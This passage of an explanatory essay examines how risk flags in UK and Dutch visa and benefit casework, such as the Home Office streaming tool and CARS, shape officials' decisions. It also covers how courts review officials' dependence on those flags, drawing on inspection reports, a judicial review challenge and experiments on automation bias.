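# Risk Flags in Government Casework and How Courts Examine Officials' Dependence on Them

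## How does a risk flag come to influence an official's decision?

Public bodies that handle many cases often sort them by apparent risk before an official decides them. A triage system is the software or scoring procedure that does the sorting, and a risk flag is the label, score or colour that marks a case as high risk. British, Canadian, Dutch and Austrian authorities have used triage systems in areas such as visas, marriages, welfare benefits and help for the unemployed. An official usually still makes the final decision. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, call this partial automation and point out that the sorting can determine what kind of human judgement a case receives.

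When a flag is followed by an adverse decision, such as a refusal, an investigation, a penalty or a loss of support, the person concerned may suspect that the official simply followed the software. That is sometimes true, but flagged cases can also end in adverse decisions for ordinary, lawful reasons. An official's dependence on a flag is the extent to which the decision would have differed had the flag been absent or different. Dependence is excessive when it replaces the judgement that the law requires of the official.

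### One application, from form to refusal

Dina, an invented applicant, is a self-employed dressmaker who wants to spend six weeks with her sister in Leeds. She earns £15,000 a year from dressmaking and £5,000 from investments. The trip will cost her £1,800. She had a holiday in Dublin three years ago. The office that handles her application works roughly as Neal (2023) described British practice in *An inspection of visit visa operations*. Neal was then the government's independent inspector of borders and immigration.

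A clerk first loads the application into the casework system and types some fields by hand, including income, which may need converting into pounds. Clerks had daily targets of 50 applications in Liverpool and 70 in Croydon, and one told Neal's inspectors that they were "just looking for trigger words". A team leader in Liverpool had also emailed clerks to tell them to leave out additional income from investments, friends or family. Dina's clerk follows a similar instruction and enters £15,000.

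Suppose the office then scores the application using the four tests that the Home Office, the British interior ministry, adopted in August 2020. The tests were recent travel to the UK or Ireland (or residence in much of Europe), a trip costing no more than 10% of annual income, two years in work, and a stay of less than a month. An applicant who met three of the four was "non-complex". Dina passes on travel and work but fails on length of stay, so her result depends on the cost of her trip. With her true income of £20,000, the limit would be £2,000 and she would pass. But the system records her income as £15,000, which lowers the limit to £1,500, so she fails and her application is classed as "complex".

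That label is Dina's risk flag, although the Home Office would not call it one. It describes the label as a way to match each case with an official of a suitable grade. Yet *Complexity Application Routing Solution* (2023), the Home Office's guidance on visit visas, tells staff to record the label using a function named "Change risk rating". The label used to cover two different groups of applications, which the 2023 guidance gave separate codes. Some matched a risk profile, meaning a combination of attributes that officials had linked to past abuse. Others, like Dina's, had too few signs of being easy.

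The flag sends Dina's application to a different queue before anyone has assessed it. Unflagged applications normally go to junior officials, who can grant a visa but not refuse one, so they have to pass the case up if they have doubts. Flagged applications go straight to more senior officials, who can do either. One official can therefore refuse Dina, while refusing an identical unflagged application would normally take two, one to raise the doubt and another to act on it. Neal also found that cases passed up did not count towards the junior officials' daily figures, which gives them some reason to grant.

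The senior official may order extra checks, then has to decide whether Dina is a genuine visitor who will leave on time and can cover her costs. Dina has to show this. The official sees irregular payments in her bank statements, is not satisfied, and refuses her application. A manager may check the decision before or after it is sent.

### Rules, scores and learned models

The tests in Dina's case are fixed rules, so anyone with the list could work out her result on paper. The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (family migration)* (2025), which covers marriage and family visas, also uses fixed rules but sets a stricter threshold. Unless a single strong attribute settles the matter first, an applicant needs all eleven listed attributes to count as non-complex, and one with only ten is flagged. By 2023, the Home Office required three of nine attributes for visits, at least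 one of which had to be checkable against objective evidence or official records. In both documents, the Home Office denies that this is automated decision-making or machine learning.

Fixed rules can still be sensitive to small changes. An earlier British tool used a tree of yes/no questions to rate visa applications green, amber or red. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) reports staff as saying that temporarily deleting one question had turned some normally green cases amber.

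A statistical score replaces the checklist with weights. An analyst takes past cases with known outcomes and estimates how much each attribute raises or lowers the chance of the outcome that the public body wants to avoid. In logistic regression, a common method, the estimated probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

where each $x$ is an attribute of the case and each $b$ is a weight estimated from the past cases. The public body then picks a threshold $t$ and flags every case with $p \geq t$. Lowering $t$ catches more of the cases that would have gone wrong, and flags more people whose cases would not have. No formula supplies the right value of $t$ until somebody has decided how bad each kind of mistake is.

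A machine-learned model also estimates $p$ from past cases, but the training procedure finds the relevant combinations of attributes, perhaps across hundreds of small decision trees. The categories overlap, since many textbooks count logistic regression as machine learning and a Home Office risk profile is a fixed rule with statistical evidence behind it. For dependence, the practical difference is whether an official can see why the case was flagged. Dina's official could in principle trace her flag to the income field and find the missing £5,000, but could not do so from a score of 0.71 alone. The analyst's choice of outcome also matters, because a model trained on past refusals predicts whom officials would have refused, not necessarily who will overstay.

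### Four routes from flag to refusal

If officials refused half of flagged applications and one in twenty of the rest, at least four mechanisms could produce that gap, and they can operate together.

The flag may carry real information. If applicants with little money tend to fail the income test, and officials refuse people who cannot fund their trip, flags and refusals will be correlated even if officials never see the flags and so don't depend on them. But information about a group can be weak evidence about a person. Neal examined one profile that flagged applicants of a particular nationality who sought six-month visas at a particular place. The Home Office justified the profile by saying that around 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa. Roughly 94% had not, so an official who refused people merely for matching would mostly refuse people with no such history.

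The Home Office seems inconsistent about whether officials should use this kind of information. It tells them in its guidance not to base their assessment on the routing, but it lets senior officials consult the risk profiles. Managers also told Neal's inspectors that caseworkers unaware of a risk would not necessarily make the right decision.

The flag may trigger extra checks that find more problems, such as telephoning an employer, verifying a bank statement or interviewing a sponsor. According to Neal, such checks found 80 to 100 forgeries in one week in Croydon, notably more than staff used to find before the routing tool was introduced. But extra checks will find more forgeries even if flagged applicants are no more likely to use them. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 applicants use forged papers, flagged or not, and a check catches 80% of forgeries. If the office checks every flagged file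 and one in ten of the others, it will find 40 forgeries per 1,000 flagged applicants and 4 per 1,000 unflagged ones, even though the two groups are equally honest. If the office then uses these results in its next set of risk profiles, as the Home Office tells staff to do, the flag will appear to have been accurate.

The order of the checks also matters. Neal's inspectors found that, for one nationality, managers had abandoned the prescribed sequence because the profile created too much work. Officials instead decided each case first and sent it for checking only if they had decided to grant the visa. The checks could therefore overturn a decision to grant a visa but not a decision to refuse one.

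The flag may shape how an official reads ambiguous evidence. Irregular payments into Dina's account are what one would expect of a dressmaker with seasonal customers, but they might also be loans taken to inflate her bank balance. An official who already thinks "high risk" may settle on the second reading and stop looking. Bolt warned of this confirmation bias and thought that tough productivity targets could make it worse. In Istanbul in November 2016, officials averaged 137 decisions a day each, which left just over three minutes per decision. Managers told his inspectors that the colour was only an indicator, but when inspectors later disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the colour to defend those decisions.

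A related term is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of seeking and weighing other information. Experiments have found mixed evidence for it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people never consult readily available evidence against the system's output, from a strong form, in which they know of that evidence and follow the output anyway.

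Finally, managers may review only overrides, the decisions that depart from what the flag suggests. Under the regime that Bolt inspected, an official needed a manager's approval to grant a red application but not to refuse one. Managers did not have to check decisions that matched the colour, except as part of general quality assurance. Overrides therefore took more time and invited scrutiny, which can influence officials even if they don't believe the flag. Officials also get little correction, because nobody routinely looks for mistakes in decisions that agree with the flag. One official told inspectors that, having never had any feedback, they assumed all their decisions were correct.

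There is a fair case for having managers review decisions that go against the flag. Managers are scarce, and if the flags are accurate, reviewing decisions to grant red applications should catch the most errors. Bolt himself thought these referrals were an effective safeguard against error. The pressure to follow the colour also did not stop officials from overriding it. Officials in Croydon made over 3,600 decisions against the colour in two months, with five managers in post to review them. By the time of Neal's inspection, the Home Office wanted managers to review 10% of both flagged and unflagged decisions, though they struggled to keep up when many new staff arrived.

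Only some of this influence is improper. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli et al.) notes that UK administrative law jealously guards who may exercise a power that Parliament has conferred. The official who holds the power must therefore be the one who uses it. An official still does so when refusing Dina a visa on evidence that would have persuaded a colleague who never saw the flag. The same is true when the refusal rests on a proven forgery, even if without the flag nobody would have checked and Dina would probably have got the visa. That refusal depends entirely on the flag, but it appears proper if the choice of whom to check was itself lawful. The problem arises when an official uses the flag in place of evidence, or refuses because granting the visa would mean finding a manager. Neither reason bears on whether Dina will go home.

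### Wrong flags and missing flags

Researchers distinguish commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong output from an automated aid, from omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the aid did not point it out. Kazim and Tomlinson trace the distinction to the psychologists Mosier and Skitka, and say that recommending an action invites commission errors while raising alerts invites omission errors. A risk flag partly recommends and partly alerts, so it can lead to either error. Dina's official would make a commission error by refusing her because a data-entry mistake led to her being labelled "complex". A junior official would make an omission error by accepting a forged bank statement because the application arrived unflagged.

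Courts will tend to see the first sort, because people don't sue over a visa they should not have received. In other fields, a missing flag can hurt the person directly, such as when the system is meant to identify people who need help.

An official can also misuse an accurate flag. Kazim and Tomlinson give the example of someone using an output designed for one decision to make another. A busy official could make this mistake by reading a label that means "give this to a senior colleague" as "this person is probably lying".

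### What a court examines

Most people refused a visit visa for the United Kingdom have no right of appeal, so Dina's remedy is judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public decision was lawful. *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), a guide for civil servants, explains that claims against public authorities start in the Administrative Court or the Upper Tribunal. The judge asks, among other things, whether the official had the power to decide, followed a fair procedure, considered what the law required and made a decision that a reasonable official could have made.

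The Legal Action Group, a legal charity and publisher, describes judicial review as a supervisory jurisdiction. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*, the court will not substitute its own view of the correct decision, and the public body may be able to make the same decision again, provided it does so lawfully. Dina could therefore win and then receive a second refusal with better reasons. On an appeal on the merits, by contrast, a judge could read her bank statements and conclude that she is a genuine visitor.

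*Mohd Nawaz, R (on the application of) v The Secretary of State*, a 2017 case about people accused of cheating in English tests, shows how much this narrows the argument. An applicant's own evidence that they spoke good English was unlikely to be decisive in judicial review. Records from a look-up tool, together with human verification, were an adequate basis for the Home Office's finding of deception.

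The claimant normally has to prove that the decision was unlawful. Dina already bore the burden of proof before the official, so this is a further burden. Precedent facts, which must exist before a public body has the power to act at all, are an exception. A court decides those for itself, and the Legal Action Group notes that neither side then bears the burden of proof. Whether Dina is a genuine visitor is not a precedent fact, because the Immigration Rules leave that question to the official.

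The court also starts from the public body's account when the parties dispute what the official did. In a digest of the *McVey* case, the New Law Journal's *Judicial review* (2010) sets out the basic rule that, without cross-examination, the court assumes the facts in the defendant's evidence are correct unless documents show that they cannot be. Cross-examination is rare in judicial review, so if an official signs a statement that they considered Dina's case on its merits, the court will ordinarily assume that they did. Local Government Lawyer reported that the Administrative Court's guide now stresses that the court assesses legality and does not find facts.

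A court usually doesn't need to determine what an official was thinking. In a visitor's claim lodged with the Upper Tribunal in 2025, the applicant argued that the official had in effect accused her of deception without letting her respond, and that the refusal was irrational because it failed to take due account of relevant matters. A judge can assess both arguments largely from the case documents. Likewise, Dina could complain that her refusal letter ignored £5,000 of income without mentioning software. Kazim and Tomlinson also point out that if an official overlooked a relevant consideration, a court may not have to ask whether automation bias was the cause.

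A claim is harder when the letter looks fine. The official has mentioned the income, found the payments irregular and reached a conclusion open to a reasonable official, but nearly everyone else with the same flag has received a similar letter. Kazim and Tomlinson describe a triage system in which every case flagged as high risk receives an adverse decision. They think a court may then have to examine whether officials had become too dependent on the flag. They doubt that many officials will admit to this, and expect the evidence to lie in data on decision patterns, if the government collects such data and outsiders can get it. Accurate flags, extra checks, slanted reading and one-sided review could each have produced the same refusals, and the judge may have to decide which of them did. Lord Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, observed in a lecture that courts had only started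 to deal with automated government in the first judicial review cases.

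## What happened to people whose cases were flagged?

In January and February 2017, officials in Croydon refused about 4% of the visit-visa applications that the Home Office's software, the streaming tool, had rated green and just over half of those it had rated red. The Home Office used the tool from 2015 until August 2020. Two Dutch systems are useful comparisons, one that scored childcare benefit claims and another that is still used to advise officials on how closely to examine short-stay visa applications.

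### How the streaming tool rated an application

The tool assigned each application a colour based on a series of yes/no questions about its data. According to the Home Office definitions given in Bolt, green applications were more likely to have known positive attributes and evidence of compliance. Amber ones had little evidence, or evenly balanced evidence, and so had "potential for refusal". Red ones appeared more likely to be refused because of the applicant's circumstances. The Istanbul office added a "super green" rating for people who had travelled to the UK before and were applying in similar circumstances, and gave those applications to more junior staff.

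The amber and red definitions refer to refusal, not to anything the applicant might do in Britain, so a red rating was close to a forecast of the official's own decision. Managers said they did supply the tool with data on earlier visitors' known abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions.

Croydon adopted the tool in early 2015 and Istanbul in August 2016. Overseas offices could adapt the questions to local conditions. Istanbul updated its version more often than Croydon did, and its staff seemed to trust the ratings less.

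Bolt's account of the questions does not mention nationality. Its role emerged later, after the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a non-profit that challenges harmful uses of technology, had spent a long time asking the Home Office how the tool worked. The Digital Freedom Fund, which helped pay for their legal work, says the two groups found that some nationalities appeared to go straight into the high-risk group. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020), the Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, and anyone who held one automatically received a red rating. Other nationalities could still push an application towards amber or red in combination with other answers. If Dina, the dressmaker, had held a listed nationality, she would have been rated red whether or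 not the clerk recorded her full income.

The Equality Act 2010 generally prohibits public bodies from treating people worse because of their nationality, but it lets a minister authorise exceptions in immigration work. The authorisation used for the streaming tool allowed a "more rigorous examination" of applications from people of listed nationalities, but it did not allow officials to count nationality against an applicant when deciding the application.

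### Two months in Croydon

Bolt obtained the outcomes of visit-visa applications in Croydon for January and February 2017. The table adds approximate numbers of refusals, calculated from his percentages, and the number of decisions managers expected from each official per day.

| Rating | Applications | Refused | Approximate refusals | Daily benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.64% | 494 | 75 |
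| Amber | 3,662 | 18.92% | 693 | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.41% | 3,301 | 25 |

A red application was about 14 times as likely to be refused as a green one. Red applications made up 27% of the total and 74% of the refusals. Bolt and the UK Human Rights Blog both give a success rate of 48.59% for red applications. For green applications, the blog gives a rate of around 99.5%, but Bolt gives 96.36% for the same office and period as the red figure.

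We cannot tell from these figures alone whether officials depended on the colours or the colours were accurate. But a red rating did not always lead to refusal. Officials granted about 3,120 red applications in two months, even though a manager was supposed to approve each grant. Of the roughly 3,600 decisions that departed from the rating, about 86% favoured the applicant.

The settlement figures are odder, because Croydon granted 72.22% of the red applications but only 62.5% of the amber ones. These applications came from people who wanted to live in the UK, often with a spouse. If officials had simply followed the colours, they would have granted a larger share of the amber applications. The result deserves some caution because Bolt doesn't give the number of applications. The percentages match 13 grants out of 18 and 5 out of 8, though larger groups in the same proportions would also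 produce them. If the groups were as small as 18 and 8, a couple of different decisions would have reversed the order.

There may also be a real difference between settlement and visit decisions. Much of a settlement decision depends on whether the applicant has supplied specified documents, such as proof of the sponsor's income. A visit decision depends heavily on whether the official believes the applicant will go home, and a colour rating can influence that judgement more. The benchmark for settlement was also 12 decisions a day whatever the rating, so officials had much more time for each case.

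### Six minutes for green, eighteen for red

For visit applications, the colour determined how long an official could spend on a file without falling behind. Croydon's benchmarks, spread over a working day of about seven and a half hours, allowed six minutes for a green application, 13 for an amber and 18 for a red. Istanbul expected 100 super green decisions a day, 70 green, 35 amber and 30 red. Managers said they had agreed the numbers with staff and meant them to be "stretching but achievable".

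Extra time could help a red applicant, since an official with 18 minutes is more likely to reach a letter on page 40 that explains an odd payment on page 12. It also gives the official longer to find a reason to refuse. For green applications, the six-minute benchmark made it easier to grant the visa than to refuse it, even when something looked slightly wrong, because a refusal needs a written notice with reasons, which is hard to fit into that time.

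The colour also affected what remained on file. The Home Office told officials to keep no documents when they granted a green application, but to keep copies of relevant documents for amber and red grants and for all refusals. Officials did not always comply. Bolt's inspectors examined 409 decisions of various kinds, and for 81 of them could not confirm from the retained documents that the decision was reasonable. In Croydon, officials used nearly the same generic text in 13 notes explaining why they had granted visas. They recorded the colour and wrote that they had taken the applicant's circumstances into account, but did not describe those circumstances. In one such note, on an amber application, the official recorded that a set of extra checks was complete, but the Home Office later admitted that nobody had carried them out.

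Anyone who reviewed such a file later would find the colour and very little else. This may partly explain why managers cited the ratings when inspectors disputed decisions. In one case, an official had granted a visa but wrongly recorded that the applicant's sponsor was a British citizen. The Home Office defended the grant, replying that the note was inaccurate but the decision was correct, and that the tool had rated the application as low risk because of previous travel. Bolt does not say how often managers used a red rating to defend a refusal, which would matter more to applicants.

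The mandatory reviews concentrated on decisions that departed from the rating. Croydon was supposed to have eight managers but had five, so reviewing every departure would have meant around 18 reviews per manager per working day, on top of their other duties. The managers told inspectors that they had been unable to do any random sampling. A refusal of a red-rated application could therefore easily be issued without a second person having read it.

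Inspectors sampled visit visa refusals from January 2017 and disputed 11 of 49 in Croydon and five of 50 in Istanbul. By the time Bolt reported, the Home Office had reversed six of these 16 decisions, upheld three and agreed to reassess the other seven. Bolt does not break these figures down by colour, so they do not show whether applicants rated red suffered more mistakes than others.

One case shows the harm a mistaken refusal can do. A delivery driver in Israel applied to visit Britain for five days with his wife and son. His employer, a large soft drinks company, was paying for the trip for 700 employees and their relatives. The Home Office contacted the employer, who confirmed everything, but an official still refused the application, partly because there was "nothing to show that your income is as stated". After the inspectors objected, the Home Office decided to grant the visa, but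 the group had already travelled. The employer then declined to pay for a separate trip, so the Home Office refused the application again. Bolt pointed out that the driver now had a refusal on his immigration record that could count against him in future.

### The Home Office rejects the warning

Bolt recommended that the Home Office change its reviews to take account of confirmation bias, particularly when officials granted green applications. The Home Office rejected this. It did not agree that the rating determined how an official decided an application, because officials had to assess every application against the Immigration Rules whatever its colour. It added that a new review regime, introduced in April 2017 after the inspection, included samples from all three colours and a daily random check.

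The random check was a sensible answer to part of the criticism, because it could catch mistakes in decisions that agreed with the rating. The rest of the reply did not address Bolt's concern. He had warned of "a risk that the streaming tool becomes a de facto decision-making tool", but had not concluded that the colours determined decisions. An official can assess an application against every rule and still give too little weight to evidence that contradicts the colour. The Home Office described the required procedure but offered no data on how officials acted in practice.

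A Home Office manager later told Neal's inspectors that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue". This was not literally true, since Croydon granted nearly half of its red applications. But it suggests that at least one manager had seen the colours as recommendations, which the Home Office had denied they were.

### The challenge that no court decided

JCWI, represented by Foxglove, filed a claim for judicial review in June 2020. *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020) reported that JCWI asked the High Court to find the tool unlawful and to suspend its use until the Home Office had completed a substantive review.

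The discrimination argument started from the minister's authorisation, which covered only closer examination. If a red rating also made officials more inclined to refuse, nationality was affecting decisions as well as the amount of scrutiny, and the authorisation could not justify that. To show that this was happening, Foxglove relied on confirmation bias, the gap between red and green success rates, and Bolt's report. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, it cited Bolt as saying that the streaming tool *had become* a de facto decision-making tool. This overstated his finding, which was only that there was a risk of this happening.

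The claimants also argued that the system was irrational because its earlier results influenced its later ones. A nationality could join the suspect list if the Home Office associated it with many "adverse events", which included refused visa applications. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, their applications are equally strong, and officials would ordinarily refuse 100 from each group. The Home Office lists only the first country. If the red rating leads officials to refuse another 50 applicants from that country, it will have 150 adverse events at the next review and the other will have 100, which will make the listing appear correct.

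This loop occurs only if the rating affects the outcome, either by biasing officials or by leading to extra checks that find faults the same checks would also have found among unlisted applicants. If the colour did neither, both countries would have 100 refusals, and there would be no more reason to keep the first on the list than to add the second. So both of the claimants' main arguments depended on a factual question about how officials behaved. A separate complaint, which did not depend on that question, was that the Home Office had failed to carry out a data protection impact assessment, an analysis of the risks to people's personal data.

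The court never considered any of this. On 3 August 2020, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool "pending a redesign of the process", though they denied that the tool was discriminatory. Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* quotes a commitment in the letter to complete the redesign by 30 October 2020. In the meantime, officials would sort applications without considering nationality. The suspension took effect on 7 August.

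*Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (Monckton Chambers, 2020), an announcement by the claimants' barristers, calls the case the first known successful legal challenge to an algorithmic decision-making system. The challenge succeeded in that the Home Office withdrew the tool and agreed to disclose equality and data protection assessments for any new one. But the case ended without a ruling on whether the tool was unlawful, and the reported promises all concerned future applications, not refusals officials had already issued.

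The withdrawal is not much of an admission either. The pandemic had cut the number of visit applications, and senior managers later told Neal's inspectors that this had made it a good time to replace the tool. They also acknowledged that the legal challenge had made them reconsider their approach, and both explanations are probably true.

### Nationality comes back

The first replacement used the four tests that Dina faced, none of which mentioned nationality. A little over a year later, on 30 October 2021, the Home Office issued a new version of the policy that brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination, again with a minister's authorisation. In November it renamed the system the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS) and automated part of the sorting, but kept the labels "complex" and "non-complex".

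Neal counted 41 risk profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that sent matching applicants to the complex queue. Each profile combined nationality with other attributes, so the system no longer flagged people for their nationality alone. The criteria for listing a nationality were also narrower. They used asylum claims and refusals for reasons such as deception, whereas the old list had counted refused applications more generally. This weakens the feedback loop but doesn't remove it, because officials still find more deception among the people they check more often.

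Neal concluded that the system appeared to comply with equality law and that the Home Office had designed it without the ethical problems of the streaming tool. Senior managers were confident about this, and one called the process "legally bulletproof". Each profile had an equality impact assessment, which considers how a policy affects groups such as women or ethnic minorities, but some of these assessments were weak. Five cited Wikipedia for statistics, and one relied on what looked like a website of teaching materials for schoolchildren. Ten of the 45 assessments were overdue for review.

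Staff had also built unofficial systems alongside the official one. One office kept a shared notebook of warning signs that Neal's inspectors regarded as de facto risk profiles, some of which used characteristics protected by equality law. In one office, officials had to refer first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, and the inspectors could not establish a legal basis for this. One office sent files from certain application centres to senior officials even when the result was "non-complex". An applicant could therefore be treated much like someone with a risk flag without matching any official profile.

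Neal's inspectors also looked for signs that the new label influenced decisions. In 81 of 100 sampled applications, they were completely satisfied that there was no evidence of this. In the other 19, the official had written that they took the routing into account. Officials explained that this was standard wording, and the Home Office said it needed the note to show that someone of the right grade had decided the case. The officials the inspectors observed did not seem to consult the label, and several said they never looked at it.

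This is better evidence than the Home Office offered in 2017, but it has limits. A case file rarely records an influence that the official did not notice, and officials may behave differently with an inspector beside them. The label is also hard to ignore because it determines the grade of official who receives the file, so a senior official who never opens the routing note still knows roughly what it contains.

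Flagged applicants waited longer. Neal examined the applications that the Home Office received worldwide on 1 November 2022. The Home Office decided about 92% of the non-complex ones within its target of 15 working days, but only 50% of the complex ones. When a junior official started on an application classed as non-complex and then passed it to a more senior one, the figure was 30%. All these applicants had paid the same standard fee. Neal did not publish refusal rates for the two queues, so there is no equivalent of the Croydon table for the system that replaced the streaming tool.

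The Home Office (2023) accepted all five of Neal's recommendations and made CARS permanent. It reviewed the risk profiles, decided that none needed to change, and reminded staff to follow only published or centrally approved guidance. In May 2023 it issued new guidance on the visit-visa version, which it renamed CARS(V). The UK government has since published a transparency record for CARS(V).

*An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026) covers an inspection that Bolt led in 2025, during a second period as chief inspector. The system had grown by then, with more than 200 risk profiles for visits, and the Home Office was also using CARS for marriage and family visas and some student visas. Between January 2024 and June 2025 it classed 896,185 visit applications as complex, or 21.2% of the total. The share had been 42% on the single day in 2022 that Neal examined. Managers had told Neal that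 they intended to be bolder with the tool and expected more non-complex cases as a result, but one day is a weak basis for comparison.

Tuckett gives outcomes for one flagged group, the 29,402 applications from sponsored students that CARS classed as complex between March 2024 and April 2025. Officials granted 69% of them and refused 23%, and most of the rest were withdrawn. In 43% of these cases, officials carried out no interview or additional check. For those applicants, "complex" mainly meant that a more senior person decided the application. Without the refusal rate for non-complex students, it is impossible to say how much worse the flagged ones did.

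Officials have remained under time pressure through all the changes of name. In 2025, they were expected to decide 22 to 35 complex visit applications a day, or 35 to 80 non-complex ones, depending on the countries involved. Some junior officials who handled student visas felt that senior managers expected them to grant every non-complex application.

The Home Office still says CARS is not a decision-making tool. In the foreword to the 2026 report, Bolt agreed that CARS made the work more efficient but wrote that "the routing does affect the level of scrutiny an application receives". He thought some mistrust was inevitable while the system's profiles remained secret, and recommended somewhat more openness. CARS was still in use at the time of that inspection.

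### A score without a reason

Dutch officials who reviewed childcare-benefit claims had much less to go on than Croydon's officials, who worked with a list of questions that a manager could have explained. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which also paid the benefit, introduced a risk classification model that learned from earlier claims which combinations of attributes tended to accompany errors. It scored each claim, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring claims by hand. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why a claim had scored highly.

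That makes it difficult to review a case well. An official who knows that the model flagged a case because of a sudden rise in childcare hours can ask the parent about the hours and close the case if the answer is convincing. If the official knows only that the score is high, they can either examine everything, which takes time, or look until they find a fault. Many claims contain some small fault, such as a missing signature, even when the parent has been honest.

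At the time, the Dutch tax authority often reclaimed an entire year's benefit when a parent could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs, even if the fault was small. Some families faced bills of tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The Dutch Data Protection Authority also found that the model had used whether a claimant held Dutch nationality as an indicator of risk, which it considered discriminatory. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

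The model was only partly responsible for the scandal. The tax authority also investigated entire childcare agencies and stopped payments to all their customers, so many of the parents it wrongly pursued had not been picked out by a score. The harsh recovery rule hurt these parents as well as those the model had flagged. The model selected people for review in a way that the reviewers could not question. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the tax authority no longer uses the model.

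### Advice on how hard to look

The Dutch foreign ministry uses a simpler system for short-stay visas, known by its Dutch initials as IOB, for "information-supported decision-making". The ministry describes the system in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Information Supported Decision* and says it has used it since 2017. IOB follows fixed if-then rules. It first checks whether the ministry or its partners in the immigration system already hold information about the applicant, sponsor or employer. It then checks whether the application matches a profile, a set of characteristics that the ministry has drawn from past applications, such as the purpose of the trip and where the person applied. The official receives advice on how intensively to examine the application.

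The ministry says that this advice is never a ground for refusing a visa and that its impact is therefore "minimal", yet the register lists IOB under "impactful algorithms". The ministry also compares final decisions with the advice to check that officials are not automatically granting or refusing visas because of it. This is a more useful precaution than anything the Home Office described in 2017. But the check is slightly odd if the advice concerns only how closely to examine an application, since officials would still have to decide the outcome themselves. The ministry seems to recognise that they may read "examine this closely" as "refuse this".

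Comparing decisions with advice does not test whether the advice is fair. If the profiles flag applicants from one country more often than the evidence justifies, those applicants would face more questions and longer waits even if officials judged every case independently. The ministry's entry describes no test for this kind of bias. It lists a data protection assessment, which is not public, and a human rights assessment, which the ministry said it had carried out but not yet published. The code is not public either.

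In 2023 the newspaper *NRC* and Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, reported that the ministry's profiles had used nationality, sex and age, and that its own data protection officer had urged it to stop using these characteristics to profile applicants. The ministry argues that IOB makes decisions more objective because they no longer rest on an official's judgement alone. That would be true if the profiles accurately reflected risk, but if they reflected where officials had looked hardest in the past, officials would mostly end up checking the same people again. When the ministry last updated its entry, in March 2025, it listed IOB as in use.

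## Do officials follow risk flags more than they should?

In most studies so far, officials have taken risk scores into account without following them automatically. Scores and recommendations changed some decisions, sometimes more for one group of people than for another. Much of the evidence comes from Dutch survey experiments, American child-protection hotlines and bail decisions in Kentucky. None of these studies observed visa officials working to daily targets like Croydon's.

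### Three teachers and a score

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that supposedly predicted future performance. About half read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate.

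The scores always conflicted with the written evaluations. The teacher with the lowest score had a positive or mixed evaluation, while a colleague with a higher score had a negative one. Participants who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher therefore followed the score over the written evaluations. If people defer to computers in particular, more participants would dismiss that teacher when they thought the score came from an algorithm.

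The table shows how many did. In the second and third studies, the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname for about half the participants and a Dutch one for the others. The surname comparison includes only participants of Dutch descent.

| Study | Participants | Followed algorithm's score | Followed experts' score | Followed score, Dutch surname | Followed score, Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
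| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Most participants overrode the score, whether they were told it came from an algorithm or from experts. In the first two studies, the differences in how often participants followed each source were small enough to be due to chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than the experts.

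This is good evidence that people don't defer more to computers than to experts in this task, but it does not measure dependence directly. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared two sources of advice and did not include a group that received no score. People could follow experts and algorithms equally often and still depend heavily on both. In this case they probably didn't. In the first study, 11.2% of those advised by the algorithm dismissed the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. Almost the same share dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, so the score may have influenced hardly anyone.

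The second study also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches an existing stereotype. Participants were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan surname. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the result is significant at the usual 5% level only if we test for a difference in the predicted direction (p = 0.042), not in either direction (p = 0.083). The researchers had registered their prediction in advance, which is a fair reason to use the first figure.

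A bigger problem is that nearly all of the difference came from participants who thought experts had produced the scores. They followed the score for 12.9% of teachers with Moroccan surnames and 6.2% of those with Dutch ones. Among participants advised by the algorithm, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The sample was too small to establish that the two groups of participants differed, so the result doesn't show that algorithms reduce prejudice. But the study provides little direct evidence of selective adherence to an algorithm.

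The third study took place a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. This time, participants were less likely to act on a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan surname. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and more suspicious of algorithms. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between algorithm and experts was smaller and could have been due to chance.

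Civil servants may also have given the answers they thought they should give, especially since a panel linked to the government had invited them. Both explanations could be true, but we still wouldn't know how the same people would have treated a real file a year earlier.

### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

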